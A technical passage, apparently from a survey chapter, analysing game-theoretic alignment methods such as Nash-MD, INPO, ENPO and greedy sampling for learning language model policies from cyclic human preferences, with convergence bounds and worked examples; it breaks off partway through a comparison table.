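for every response i, where (Pπ)(i) is the rate at which i beats π and c is a constant. Suppose two policies π₁ and π₂ both satisfy this. Subtract one equation from the other, multiply by π₁(i) − π₂(i), and add up over all responses. The left side becomes β[KL(π₁,π₂) + KL(π₂,π₁)]. The right side is zero, because P(i,j) + P(j,i) = 1 makes the winning margins cancel in pairs. The two policies must therefore be the same. With β = 0 the argument says nothing, and there can be many equilibria, for example when two responses are exact copies.

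### How the penalty changes the equilibrium

In the five-response example, the equilibrium without a penalty gives A, B and C probability one third each. The table shows the Nash policy for other values of β when the reference policy gives all five responses equal probability.

| β | A, B and C, each | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 20.4% | 21.0% | 17.7% |
| 0.1 | 24.7% | 19.8% | 6.2% |
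| 0.02 | 31.8% | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| 0 | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |

For β above about 0.22, the Borda winner D is the Nash policy's most common response. A heavy penalty keeps the opponent close to the reference policy, which produces E a fifth of the time, so D benefits from its strength against E. The same happens when there is a Condorcet winner. If A, D and E are the only responses, A beats both of the others, but the Nash policy produces D more often than A once β is above 0.18.

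The penalized equilibrium can also correct a lopsided reference policy, which a reward cannot do when preferences form a cycle. Suppose only A, B and C exist, and the reference policy writes A 90% of the time and B and C 5% each. As shown earlier, reward learning gives all three the same reward and leaves these proportions unchanged for every β. The Nash policy for β = 0.1 writes A 56% of the time, B 5% and C 39%. For β = 0.02, the figures are 34%, 27% and 39%. As β falls, C gains before B does because C beats A.

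The equilibrium condition also limits how badly the Nash policy can lose. No response i beats it with probability above

½ + β ln(1/π_ref(i)).

With β = 0.02, the limit for C is 0.56, and the actual value is 0.52. For a response that the reference policy produces once in 270,000 times, the limit is 0.75, so the Nash policy may be easy to beat with responses that the reference policy rarely produces.

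The KL penalty can separate the reward target from the Nash target even when judges follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses whose rewards are 0, ln 9 and ln 2. The developer can choose only among policies that write the first response exactly twice as often as the second, and a strong KL penalty can impose nearly the same restriction. Mixing the first two responses gives an average reward of 0.73, more than the 0.69 from always writing the third, so the mixture is the reward target. But the third response beats the mixture 50.5% of the time, so always writing the third is the Nash target.

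### Nash-MD

Mirror descent is a standard way to solve such games. In each round the policy shifts towards responses that do well against some opponent, while a KL term keeps it from moving too far at once. Munos and colleagues propose a version called Nash-MD, in which the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. With step size η, each round has two steps:

1. Form the blend m(i) ∝ π_t(i)^(1−ηβ) π_ref(i)^(ηβ).
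2. Give more weight to responses that beat the blend: π_{t+1}(i) ∝ m(i) exp(η (Pm)(i)).

If π* is the Nash policy, each round satisfies

KL(π*,π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL(π*,π_t) + 2η².

The factor 1 − ηβ shrinks the distance, and 2η² is the most error that one step can add. With a fixed step size, the bound therefore never falls below 2η/β. If η instead declines as 2/(β(t + 2)), the policy after T rounds satisfies

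KL(π*,π_T) ≤ 8/(β²(T + 1)).

This bound covers the last policy, the one a developer would deploy, and its constant does not depend on how rare any response is under the reference policy. But it is loose. With β = 0.1 it equals 800/(T + 1), while the uniform reference policy in the five-response example is only 0.08 from the Nash policy. The bound therefore does not guarantee any improvement over the untrained model until about round 10,000.

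The decline in η is necessary. At the largest permitted step, η = 1/β, the blend is the reference policy, and Nash-MD converges to the best reply to it. With β = 0.1, that reply produces D 31% of the time, compared with 20% for the Nash policy.

### Learning from self-play

Sparring, the bandit method described earlier, uses two learners. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that one is enough, because two identical learners that start from the same policy receive the same feedback in every round and so stay identical. In their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), the policy writes several responses, a judge compares every pair, and each response's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

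The argument for sparring is shorter here because a policy that plays itself wins exactly half the time. If the policy's regret after T rounds is Reg(T), no response beats the average of the T policies with probability above ½ + Reg(T)/T. With five responses, 10,000 rounds and multiplicative weights, this bound is about 51%. If a reward explains the preferences, SPO converges faster.

SPO's guarantee for cyclic preferences covers only the average policy. Swamy and colleagues point out that a mixture of policies is itself a policy, so in principle nobody needs to store every version of the policy. For a language model, though, someone would still have to train a network to reproduce the mixture.

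Online IPO applies the loss from the previous section to pairs of responses generated by the current policy, so it doesn't need to estimate winning rates. Its gradient ignores how changing the policy also changes which responses are generated. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the average gradient then equals that of self-play in the penalized game. Each verdict adjusts the probabilities of both responses, whereas the practical version of Nash-MD adjusts only one, so online IPO may learn more from the same data. Calandriello and colleagues also propose IPO-MD, which draws both responses from the Nash-MD blend.

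These results identify the policies at which online IPO can stop changing, but do not prove that it reaches them. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that the last policy converges with high probability for parameterized policies. This matters because the proofs for Nash-MD treat the policy as a table with a separate entry for every response, and a neural network can't change one response's probability without affecting others.

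*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO) combines an IPO-style loss with mirror descent. Its exact update is

π_{t+1}(i) ∝ π_t(i)^(1−ηβ) π_ref(i)^(ηβ) exp(η (Pπ_t)(i)).

The only difference from Nash-MD is the opponent, which is the current policy instead of the blend. This is also the repeated-training rule from the previous section with α = 1 − ηβ, so the step size decides whether it circles or settles. To carry out the update from verdicts alone, INPO has the current policy write pairs of responses and minimizes the average of

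[h(w,l) − η/2]²,

where w is the winner, l is the loser, and

h(w,l) = ln(π(w)/π(l)) − ηβ ln(π_ref(w)/π_ref(l)) − (1 − ηβ) ln(π_t(w)/π_t(l)).

With unlimited data, only the exact update minimizes this loss. INPO does not need to sample from a blend of two policies, which is awkward to do with language models.

The guarantee assumes that no policy in training changes the log-probability of any response by more than B from the reference policy. If C is the larger of Bβ and 1, the declining step size from Nash-MD gives

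KL(π*,π_T) ≤ 32C²/(β²(T + 1)).

The duality gap of the average policy shrinks as 1/√T with a suitable fixed step. Both bounds apply to the exact update and leave out the error from training on a finite batch. The *COMAL* result described earlier covers the same update with a small fixed step and is much stronger for long runs.

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) also proves that the last policy converges under mirror descent, at a rate that adapts to the structure of the preferences. According to its review, earlier algorithms either had guarantees only for the average policy or, like INPO, stabilized the last policy with an extra KL term that keeps updates close to the current policy.

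### Convergence without a penalty

A penalty makes the last policy easier to control but moves the target. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) studies optimistic multiplicative weights, which aims at the original equilibrium and approaches it at a linear rate, meaning that the error shrinks by a constant factor per round. "Optimistic" here has nothing to do with exploration. The learner extrapolates the latest change in winning rates into the next round:

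π_{t+1}(i) ∝ π_t(i) exp(η [2(Pπ_t)(i) − (Pπ_{t−1})(i)]).

In the three-cycle from the previous section, plain multiplicative weights with η = 1 doubles a small departure from the even mixture about every 47 rounds, while the extrapolated version halves it about every 44. By the time the plain learner reacts to one option's advantage, the advantage has shifted to another option. The extrapolation compensates for this delay.

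Another approach finds an equilibrium each time a user sends a prompt, without training the model. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026), the reference policy generates N responses, a preference model compares every pair, and a solver finds the equilibrium mixture over the N responses. With 16 responses, this takes 120 comparisons. A linear program solves the game exactly in O(N^3.5) time, and a mirror-descent version uses simple repeated updates instead, with the same bound on the duality gap. That bound is proportional to the preference model's error multiplied by a coverage coefficient. The method can only use responses that the reference policy generates.

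Equilibria remain computable when the learner makes a long series of decisions. Colaço Carr and colleagues study problems with a finite set of states in which the judge compares what two policies do on average over time. They prove that there is an equilibrium policy that depends only on the current state, and that a linear program can find it. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are about 95 trillion deterministic policies of this kind, but the linear program has only 121 variables. For larger problems, their iterative method converges at a rate of 1/√K, where K is the number of iterations.

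### When the equilibrium is a mixture

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) show in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* when cycles force the unpenalized equilibrium to mix responses. If there are no exact ties, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. A response that loses to another can't be an equilibrium on its own, because the opponent would switch to the response that beats it. If there is a Condorcet winner, it wins more than half the time against every other policy, so no other policy can be an equilibrium.

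A cycle among weaker responses therefore doesn't cause mixing. A mixed equilibrium includes at least three responses, since in any pair, one response beats the other, but it need not include the whole Smith set. Liu and colleagues give an example in which four responses form one cycle, but the only equilibrium divides the weight equally among three of them.

A reward agrees with every majority if r(i) > r(j) whenever i beats j. This requirement is much weaker than the Bradley-Terry model, because the reward gaps can be any size. Such a reward exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle, and it is enough to check for cycles of three. If A beats B and B beats C in a longer cycle, then either C beats A, which completes a cycle of three, or A beats C, and leaving out B makes the cycle shorter.

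To estimate how often cycles occur, Liu and colleagues suppose that m labelers each rank n responses at random. In their Luce model, every response has a weight λ. Each labeler draws a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining responses, and so on. If all weights lie between two fixed positive limits and there are at least three labelers, the probability of a majority cycle is at least

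1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

for some positive constants c₁ and c₂. The probability of a Condorcet winner falls roughly as n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. This is n^(−1/2) for three labelers and n^(−2/3) for five.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a reward model will almost certainly fail to capture human preferences, but this doesn't hold for the population from which the labelers are drawn. In the Luce model, a randomly chosen labeler prefers i to j with probability λ(i)/(λ(i) + λ(j)), which is exactly the Bradley-Terry model with r = ln λ, so the population's preference matrix has no cycles. The cycles come from the particular panel of m labelers, and they disappear as the panel grows if n is fixed and the weights differ. A learner that sends each comparison to a new labeler would be learning from the population's matrix. The theorem better describes a project in which the same few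 people label every comparison.

The assumption of bounded weights also fits real responses poorly, because a model can write a few good answers and any number of bad ones. If each response has a tenth of the weight of the one above it, a labeler ranks the best response first at least 90% of the time, however long the list is. With three labelers, at least two rank it first 97% of the time, which makes it the Condorcet winner. Cycles still become near certain as the list grows, but most of them are among poor responses that a trained model would rarely write.

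The model also draws a labeler's opinion of each response independently. Ten thousand rewordings of one answer would therefore count as ten thousand separate chances to beat the best response, although a person who dislikes one version will probably dislike the others. But the Luce model also leaves out groups of people with opposing rankings, as in Condorcet's example. Such groups can create cycles in the population itself, which adding labelers would not remove. The theorem is therefore poor evidence that cycles in real preferences are either common or rare.

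### Maximal lotteries

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove that Nash learning and its variants approximate a maximal lottery, which is the von Neumann winner used as a voting rule. This rule goes back to Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984.

In one of their examples, three of five people rank blue over red over green, and the other two rank red over green over blue. Red has the highest Borda score, but only because green is on the list. This is the weakness of Borda scores described earlier. The maximal lottery picks blue whether or not green is on the list.

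The main theoretical argument for maximal lotteries starts from Arrow's impossibility theorem, under which no deterministic rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Brandl and Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets the key conditions when chance is allowed. Swamy and colleagues note that if two groups of voters have the same maximal lottery, combining the groups doesn't change it. A developer who merges preference datasets would want this property.

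These are all properties of the equilibrium without a penalty. In the example with A, D and E, a moderate β is enough to make the policy favor a response that loses to the Condorcet winner.

### Objections to the equilibrium

In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) object that a random answer is undesirable where users need consistency. An even mixture of A, B and C gives a person who ranks them in that order their last choice a third of the time. Munos and colleagues argue that a mixture better reflects the diversity of preferences. If the three groups in Condorcet's example are equally large, a fixed response always gives a third of the users their last choice, whereas the mixture gives everyone their favorite a third of the time. This argument is good when a cycle comes from people with different tastes, but not when it comes from an AI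 judge's systematic errors, because then the mixture doesn't reflect any disagreement among users.

Liu and colleagues also say that the mixture preserves minority preferences, but this is true only when the preferences form a cycle. If 51% of people prefer one response to every alternative, the unpenalized equilibrium policy always outputs that response, whatever the other 49% prefer.

Munos and colleagues respond to another objection, that the equilibrium can shift abruptly, with an example in which it changes smoothly. Three groups of people have combined preferences that form a cycle, and the group sizes vary with a small number ε. The equilibrium gives two responses probability ⅓ + ε/2 each and the third ⅓ − ε. A policy trained on a reward without a penalty always writes one response when ε is slightly positive and a different one when ε is slightly negative.

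This smoothness depends on the size of the winning margins, though. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A with probability 0.51 each, the equilibrium is an even mixture of the three. If P(A,B) then falls to 0.49, B beats both of the others, and its share jumps from 1/3 to 1. Human and AI judges often disagree about close pairs by more than two percentage points, so a learner could easily make an error of this size.

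A KL penalty limits the jump. If no entry of the preference matrix changes by more than ε, the Nash policy shifts at most ε/(2β) of its probability from some responses to others. The proof repeats the uniqueness argument with the old and new matrices. In the example, a change of 0.02 can shift at most 10 percentage points if β = 0.1. The limit rises to 50 points if β = 0.02, so a developer has to trade off stability against closeness to the original equilibrium.

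Some developers might also want the policy to match preferences, writing each response in proportion to its support. If 60% of people prefer A to B, such a policy would write A 60% of the time, whereas a policy that keeps to the Smith set must always write A. Liu and colleagues cite later work by Shi and colleagues (2025) on whether game-based methods keep to the Smith set when preferences are noisy.

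The KL penalty does not reconcile these aims. With two responses, an even reference policy and β = 0.25, the Nash policy writes A 60% of the time when 60% prefer it, but only 83% of the time when 90% prefer it. Exact matching is impossible in a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time, the policy would have to write each response four times as often as the one it beats.

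### Letting one player move first

Pásztor and colleagues propose a different game for cyclic preferences. One policy, the Leader, writes a response. Another, the Follower, sees it and writes a response meant to beat it. The Leader aims for a response that is hard to beat even when the Follower can see it. Economists call the solution to this game a Stackelberg equilibrium. Without penalties, there is always a solution in which neither player randomizes. With positive penalties for both players, the solution is unique.

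Suppose shares a, b and c of the population hold Condorcet's three rankings, ABC, BCA and CAB, and each share is below one half. The Nash equilibrium policy writes A with probability 1 − 2c, B with 1 − 2a and C with 1 − 2b. With shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, these probabilities are 50%, 20% and 30%. The Leader always writes A, the favorite of the largest group, and the Follower replies with C, which 60% of people prefer to A.

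The Follower is most useful to someone who can ask for another answer. If the groups are the same size, a user who samples from the Nash policy has a 56% chance of seeing their favorite within two tries and 70% within three. With the Leader and Follower, the chances are 67% and 100%, because each new response beats the last and the sequence covers the whole cycle. But someone who kept asking for improvements would eventually get the original response back.

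The Leader's response can be worse than the Nash policy's by majority standards. In the five-response example, the unpenalized Leader always chooses D, the hardest single response to exploit. D is outside the Smith set, so a user who reads only the first answer gets a response that the Nash policy would never produce.

Pásztor and colleagues compute the two policies by gradient steps, with larger steps for the Follower so that it can adapt to the Leader. One language model can play both roles, since the Follower's prompt contains the Leader's answer and a request to improve it. Their theoretical guarantee covers only the average policies, and they leave convergence of the final policies as an open problem.

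### Averages and bad losses

Horwitz and colleagues object to judging a response by its average winning rate, as all the games above do. A response that some people love and others find harmful can have the same average as one that nearly everyone finds acceptable. Their risk-sensitive game replaces the average in (Pπ)(i) with a risk measure, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

One such measure uses only the worst share of cases, such as the worst third. Against an even mixture of A, B and C, response A wins half the time on average but only 20% of the time in its worst third of cases, when the opponent writes C. D wins 45% of the time against each of the three, so a player who cares only about the worst third would choose D. Risk aversion can thus move a policy out of the Smith set, for much the same reason that the Leader writes D.

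Horwitz and colleagues prove that self-play with a single policy still works despite the nonlinearity of most risk measures, provided that adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the measured risk. When β is large enough relative to the risk measure's distortion, the equilibrium is unique, and the last policy converges to it at a linear rate under the extragradient method. In each round, this method takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the policy from before the trial step.

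An average over a few sampled opponents is unbiased, but most risk measures estimated from m samples have a bias of order 1/m that more rounds of training do not remove. Horwitz and colleagues therefore estimate the bias during training and subtract it. This reduces the bias to order 1/m² for smooth measures and eliminates it for the worst-share measure.

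## Theorems on exploring when the target is an equilibrium

Most convergence proofs for Nash methods assume the preference matrix is known. In practice, a learner can make only a limited number of comparisons and has to choose which responses to compare. A response it never samples may be the one that beats its policy.

### Why optimism about rewards does not carry over

XPO, the optimistic version of online DPO, favors hypotheses under which the best policy would be much better than the reference policy. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proves that each player's value in the preference game is exactly one half under every candidate preference matrix. The game therefore has no such hypotheses, since no matrix gives the learner a higher value than any other.

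Optimism about single pairs has a similar problem, because raising the estimate of P(i,j) lowers the estimate of P(j,i) by the same amount. The matrix-game algorithm of O'Donoghue and colleagues avoids this by raising every entry in favor of one player only. But it needs a confidence interval for every pair, which is impossible for a language model.

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li et al., 2026) points out two more difficulties. A response's effective reward is its win rate against the current policy, so it changes whenever the policy does. And the duality gap measures a policy against its strongest opponent, which may produce responses that are missing from the comparison data. In the five-response example, a learner that had compared A only with B, D and E would see A beat all three and have no data showing that C beats A.

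They also cite Loftin and colleagues (2021), who found that naive optimism in games can waste samples on strategically irrelevant options. For example, the comparison between D and E decides the Borda winner but does not affect the equilibrium when there is no penalty.

### A main policy and an enhancer

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) present the first online method with a guarantee for this problem in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*. They assume that the true preferences belong to a known class of candidate preference models and that the learner can compute the Nash policy of any candidate exactly.

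They first consider learning from a fixed dataset, where pessimism is the sensible principle. The learner keeps every candidate model that fits the data about as well as the best one. It scores each policy by how well the policy does against the strongest opponent under the least favorable of these models, and picks the policy with the best score. The error shrinks as √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C measures how poorly the data cover the Nash policy against every possible opponent.

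Ye and colleagues doubt that C is ever small for language models. They cite a training run in which the average ratio of the new policy's probability for a response to the original model's exceeded e^25, about 72 billion. They also measured a KL divergence of 456 between two Gemma models of different sizes, one of which might supply data for training the other. Responses are long, so small differences in probability at each word multiply into very large ones. A fixed dataset is therefore unlikely to contain the comparisons that matter, which is the argument for collecting new ones during training.

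Their online method trains two policies. The main policy, which is the one the developer wants, plays the equilibrium of the preferences estimated so far. The second policy, which they call the enhancer, writes the other response in each comparison. To make the comparison informative, the learner picks the enhancer whose matchup with the main policy is most uncertain.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* gives a standard measure of such uncertainty. For a pair of responses i and j, it is the largest value, over all candidate models P₁ and P₂, of

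|P₁(i,j) − P₂(i,j)| / √(λ + Σ (P₁ − P₂)²),

where the sum runs over the pairs already compared and λ is a small constant. Suppose λ = 1 and two models disagree by 0.5 about a new pair. If they agree about every past pair, the data cannot tell them apart and the ratio is 0.5. If they disagree by 0.1 about each of 10,000 past pairs, the data can separate them easily and the ratio is only 0.05.

The regret of this method grows as √T, with no factor exponential in 1/β. But each round takes a lot of computation, because the learner has to fit a preference model, solve a game exactly and search for the most uncertain opponent.

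Fitting the preference model seems to be the easy part. Ye and colleagues trained reward models and preference models on the same data. With LLaMA3-8B, the preference model was right on 94.8% of reasoning comparisons in a public benchmark, and the reward model on 87.8%. On the other categories, the two were within two points of each other. A network that reads both responses together may just be better at comparing them, so this result doesn't show that preferences are cyclic.

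### How long INPO can miss a better response

INPO, the self-play method described earlier, does not solve games and learns only from pairs of the policy's own responses. Nan and colleagues prove that sampling this way can fail for a very long time.

The example has one prompt and three responses, here called G, H and L. G always beats H, H always beats L, and G and L are evenly matched. The reference policy almost always generates H. It generates G and L each with probability e^(−1/(4β)), which is one in 72 billion when β = 0.01.

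If INPO samples only H, every comparison is between two copies of H. Every policy then has the same loss, so the data don't favor any other policy over the reference policy, and in the proof INPO stays at the reference policy. Each round of n pairs contains 2n responses, and each is G or L with probability 2e^(−1/(4β)), so the chance of seeing either one in T + 1 rounds is at most 4n(T + 1)e^(−1/(4β)). For β = 0.01, INPO has at least a 50% chance of learning nothing from its first nine billion comparisons.

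An opponent that always writes G beats the reference policy almost every time and incurs a KL penalty of β × 1/(4β) = 0.25 for any β. Its payoff is about 0.75, whereas no opponent gets more than 0.5 against the Nash policy.

The proof covers β up to about 0.09. It resembles the proof by Xie and colleagues that online DPO can take exponentially long, but the construction is harder because the policy class must also contain the exact INPO updates. Both examples are worst cases, and a reference model that produces good responses one time in a hundred would not cause this problem.

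This example contains no cycle either. Nothing beats G more than half the time, and the learner fails only because it doesn't find G.

### Cautious updates and a separate explorer

Nan and colleagues propose Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), which keeps INPO's direct updates and adds a second policy, the explorer. Round t has three steps:

1. **Collect comparisons.** ENPO samples t new pairs, each with one response from an earlier policy and one from the explorer, and adds them to its dataset. It then estimates how often every response in the dataset beats the current policy, by comparing each with t fresh responses from that policy.
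2. **Update the policy cautiously.** For each stored pair, the exact INPO update would set the log-odds between the two responses to a value that depends on their winning rates. ENPO looks for the policy that comes closest to these values. It also adds a term that rewards the new policy for giving high probability to the current policy's own recent responses.
3. **Choose the next explorer.** ENPO looks for opponents about which its data still leave the most doubt.

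The extra term in step 2 has the same form as XPO's optimistic term but the opposite sign. XPO's term moves probability away from the reference policy's responses, while ENPO's keeps it on responses the current policy already generates. ENPO's term, which Nan and colleagues call pessimistic, keeps the new policy close to the previous one, so that errors in the estimated winning rates cannot move the update far in the wrong direction.

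Small steps are useful because they make the exact update move steadily towards the equilibrium. Nan and colleagues prove that if the preferences are known and the step size η is at most 4β/(1 + 4β²), each round multiplies the KL distance to the Nash policy by at most 1 − ηβ. For β = 0.1, the largest permitted step halves the distance at least every 18 rounds, about four times as fast as the guarantee in *COMAL*. ENPO uses half that step.

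For step 3, let π_t be the new policy and π any rival policy in the class. Their disagreement about two responses i and j is

D(i,j) = ln(π_t(i)/π(i)) − ln(π_t(j)/π(j)).

It is zero if both policies imply the same log-odds between i and j. ENPO chooses the explorer and the rival together so as to maximize

(average D between the current policy's responses and the explorer's)² / (λ + Σ D²),

where the sum adds up the average squared disagreement in each past round. A high score means that some rival disagrees sharply with π_t about what the explorer writes, while past comparisons could hardly have revealed the difference. This is the same kind of ratio as the uncertainty measure above, but it compares policies instead of preference models, so ENPO doesn't need a preference model.

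The example with G, H and L shows how the explorer helps. While every stored pair consists of two copies of H, D is zero on all of them for every rival, so the sum in the denominator is also zero. The highest-scoring explorer is then one that often generates the responses on which the policies differ, which in this class is a policy that favors G. ENPO will therefore probably produce, within the first few rounds, the comparison that INPO might take billions of rounds to produce.

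### The guarantee and its cost

ENPO's regret is at most of order √(CT)/β², up to logarithmic factors, where C is the coverability from XPO's theorem, applied to pairs of responses instead of single ones. The bound no longer contains an exponential in 1/β. The guarantee applies to the average of all the policies, or to the best one if someone can identify it, but not to the last policy.

The number of comparisons ENPO needs is a serious obstacle. By round t the dataset contains t(t + 1) responses, and ENPO has to compare each with t fresh responses. It can't reuse the old winning rates because they were measured against an older policy. Round 10 takes 1,100 comparisons, round 100 takes about a million, and the first 100 rounds together take about 26 million. Since the average error shrinks as 1/√T, halving it takes four times as many rounds and about 256 times as many comparisons. Nan and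 colleagues didn't try to minimize this number and expect that better sampling could reduce it.

The constants are large too. In the three-response example with β = 0.01, ENPO's regret bound takes roughly 10^18 rounds to fall below 0.25 a round, which is the regret the untrained policy would incur. INPO's lower bound stops applying after nine billion comparisons. The two theorems therefore show how differently the methods scale as β shrinks, but they don't show that ENPO is faster at β = 0.01. The reason to expect it to be faster is how its explorer works.

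A variant called Bonus-Explorer ENPO (BENPO) has a total duality gap of at most order

d ln(T|𝒫|/δ)/β,

where |𝒫| is the number of candidate preference models, d measures how varied they are, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. To get from √T to a logarithm, BENPO goes back to fitting a preference model and solving games. It resembles the method of Ye and colleagues, except that for each prompt it searches over individual responses for the most uncertain one, instead of over policies. This search is out of reach when a response can be any text. Nan and colleagues present BENPO as a theoretical result, and say it is still unknown whether a method that never solves a game can achieve logarithmic regret.

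For actual language models they use a third version, Direct ENPO, which replaces the search in step 3 with an approximation that needs less compute. The theorems don't cover this version.

### Greedy sampling

*Greedy Sampling* seems to contradict all this, since it proves logarithmic regret for a learner that uses neither optimism nor pessimism. Each round, this learner does the following:

1. It draws one response from its current policy and one from the reference policy, and a judge compares them.
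2. It fits a preference model to all the comparisons so far.
3. It adopts the Nash policy of the fitted model, exactly as estimated.

The proof depends on a property of the KL penalty. The Nash policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends on a winning rate, and winning rates lie between 0 and 1. For any candidate preference model, the Nash policy therefore satisfies

e^(−1/β) ≤ π(i)/π_ref(i) ≤ e^(1/β)

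for every response i. If a response matters to any possible Nash policy, the reference policy must already write it now and then. Drawing one response per round from the reference policy will eventually produce it.

The penalty also explains the logarithm. Near the best reply to an opponent, the penalized payoff is roughly quadratic, so a small error lowers the payoff only in proportion to the error's square. Estimation errors shrink as 1/√t and their squares as 1/t, which sums to about ln T over T rounds. Without a penalty, the loss is proportional to the error itself, which gives the √T rates described earlier.

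Kang notes that this kind of regret measures how quickly a learner recovers a whole randomized policy. Under a reward model, the learner may identify the best response long before its policy has exactly the right probabilities. When preferences form a cycle, identifying one response isn't enough, because the solution is a set of probabilities over several responses.

The logarithmic bound has a factor of e^(1/β), which the word "eventually" leaves out. Lee and colleagues work through the proof and put the full factor at e^(9/β), with (ln T)² in place of ln T. The table compares how the bounds depend on β and omits all other constants.

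| Method | Growth with T | Dependence on β | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BENPO | ln T | 1/β | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| ENPO | √T | about 1/β² | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Greedy sampling, as stated | ln T | e^(1/β) | 2.7 | 22,000 | 2.7 × 10^43 |
| Greedy sampling, according to Lee and colleagues | (ln T)² | e^(9/β) | 8,100 | 1.2 × 10^39 | about 10^391 |

Both sides of the apparent dispute are right, because the value of exploring depends on β. With β = 1, a response is at most e (about 2.7) times as likely under a Nash policy as under the reference policy, so exploring to find responses that the reference policy almost never produces has little benefit. With β = 0.01, the limit is e^100, so a response can be extremely rare under the reference policy and still common under the Nash policy. The greedy bound also holds for β = 0.01, but for any feasible number of rounds it is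 larger than the regret of an untrained policy.

*Greedy Sampling* leaves open whether the exponential factor is necessary. The example with G, H and L shows that it is, although neither paper draws this conclusion. Suppose the greedy learner has two candidate preference models, the true one and one in which all three responses are evenly matched. Until it samples G or L, both fit its data equally well. If it picks the second, its Nash policy is the reference policy, and it keeps sampling H from both sources. With β = 0.01, it has at least an even chance of doing so for nine billion rounds, losing about 0.25 in each. Greedy sampling therefore can't avoid a factor of at least e^(1/(4β)), although the true exponent may be smaller than the one in the bound.

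The simulations in *Greedy Sampling*, in which greedy and optimistic learners did about equally well, don't test this. They use six fixed responses and β = 1, which makes the exponential factor only 2.7. For general preferences, the enhancer of Ye and colleagues was also too hard to compute, so the optimistic learner instead drew several responses from the current policy and used the best as the challenger. This favors strong responses, but it can't find one that the current policy never generates.

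Pessimism is similarly optional when the dataset is fixed. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) studies games with a KL penalty and bounds the distance between policies by the error in the estimated payoffs. One step of the proof shows that if no response's logit changes by more than x, the KL divergence between the two best replies is at most x²/2, so here too the effect of small errors is only quadratic. *Greedy Sampling* has a similar theorem for fixed datasets, but its constants are very large. Even with β = 1, the required number of comparisons is the coverage of the data multiplied by about 95,000 ln(N/δ)/ε, where N is the number of candidate models and ε is the target error.

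### Bilinear preferences

Lee and colleagues remove the exponential in a different way. In their generalized bilinear model, each response has a vector of d features, φ, and

P(i,j) = σ(φ(i)ᵀ Θ φ(j)),

where Θ is an unknown matrix whose entries change sign when rows and columns are swapped. This makes P(i,j) + P(j,i) = 1. The model can represent cycles with only two features. Place A, B and C at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, and let the log-odds of one response against another be 1.6 times the sine of the angle between them. Each response then beats the next with probability 0.8, as in the running example.

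In this model, Lee and colleagues prove that the gap of a greedy Nash policy is at most proportional to the squared estimation error, for KL and for any other strongly convex penalty. The argument is neat. Let X be the gap, e the estimation error and D the distance between the policy and its strongest opponent. If the policy played against itself, the errors would cancel, because overrating i against j means underrating j against i by the same amount. The main effect of the errors is therefore at most proportional to eD. The penalty's curvature makes D at most proportional to √(X/β). Together, these give

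X ≤ constant × e√(X/β), and so X ≤ constant × e²/β.

There is also a smaller term in e², which doesn't change the result.

Up to constants and further logarithmic factors, greedy sampling then has regret of at most the smaller of

d⁴(ln T)²/(β C_min) and d²√T/√C_min.

Neither bound contains an exponential in 1/β, and the second doesn't depend on β, so it remains useful as the penalty goes to zero. Lee and colleagues also offer a method for large d that explores first and then commits. Apart from logarithmic factors and C_min, its regret depends on the rank of Θ rather than on powers of d.

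These bounds assume that the learner has an exploration policy whose responses cover every direction in feature space. C_min measures how well they cover the worst-covered direction. The second response in each comparison comes from this policy, not from the reference policy. The learner chooses its main policy greedily, but the bounds take a solution to the exploration problem as given.

Suppose that G, H and L each have their own feature. If the exploration policy writes them equally often, 1/C_min is 3. If the exploration policy is the reference policy, 1/C_min is e^(1/(4β)), which grows exponentially in 1/β and is 72 billion for β = 0.01. Nan and colleagues list this work among the methods that still depend exponentially on 1/β. The bound that Lee and colleagues state has no such dependence, but it gains one if the only source of exploration is a reference policy that rarely writes a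 good response. Lee and colleagues suggest that developers can get diverse responses by sampling from several models or at different temperatures. This is plausible for ordinary variety, but it isn't guaranteed to produce a response that all of those models rarely write.

### Finding responses and choosing the target

In all the methods here that explore deliberately, optimism affects which comparisons the learner makes, but the policy meant for deployment is not optimistic. Ye and colleagues' main policy plays the equilibrium of the estimated preferences, and ENPO's main policy stays close to its predecessor. The riskier responses come from the enhancer or explorer. This separation suits training because the developer controls both responses in every comparison and can let one of them be bad.

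The matrix-game algorithm of O'Donoghue and colleagues uses a different arrangement. It doesn't control its opponent, so it has to explore through its own optimistic play.

But better exploration can't correct a badly chosen target. Take only the cycle of A, B and C from the running example. Suppose the reference policy produces A and B about half the time each and C once in 22,000 responses, and let β = 0.01. The table shows where three learners end up. The second learner fits a reward to an equal number of comparisons of each pair.

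| Learner | A | B | C | Strongest opponent and its winning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aims for the Nash policy but never samples C | 100% | 0% | 0% | C, 80% |
| Finds C but fits a reward | 50% | 50% | 0.005% | A, 65% |
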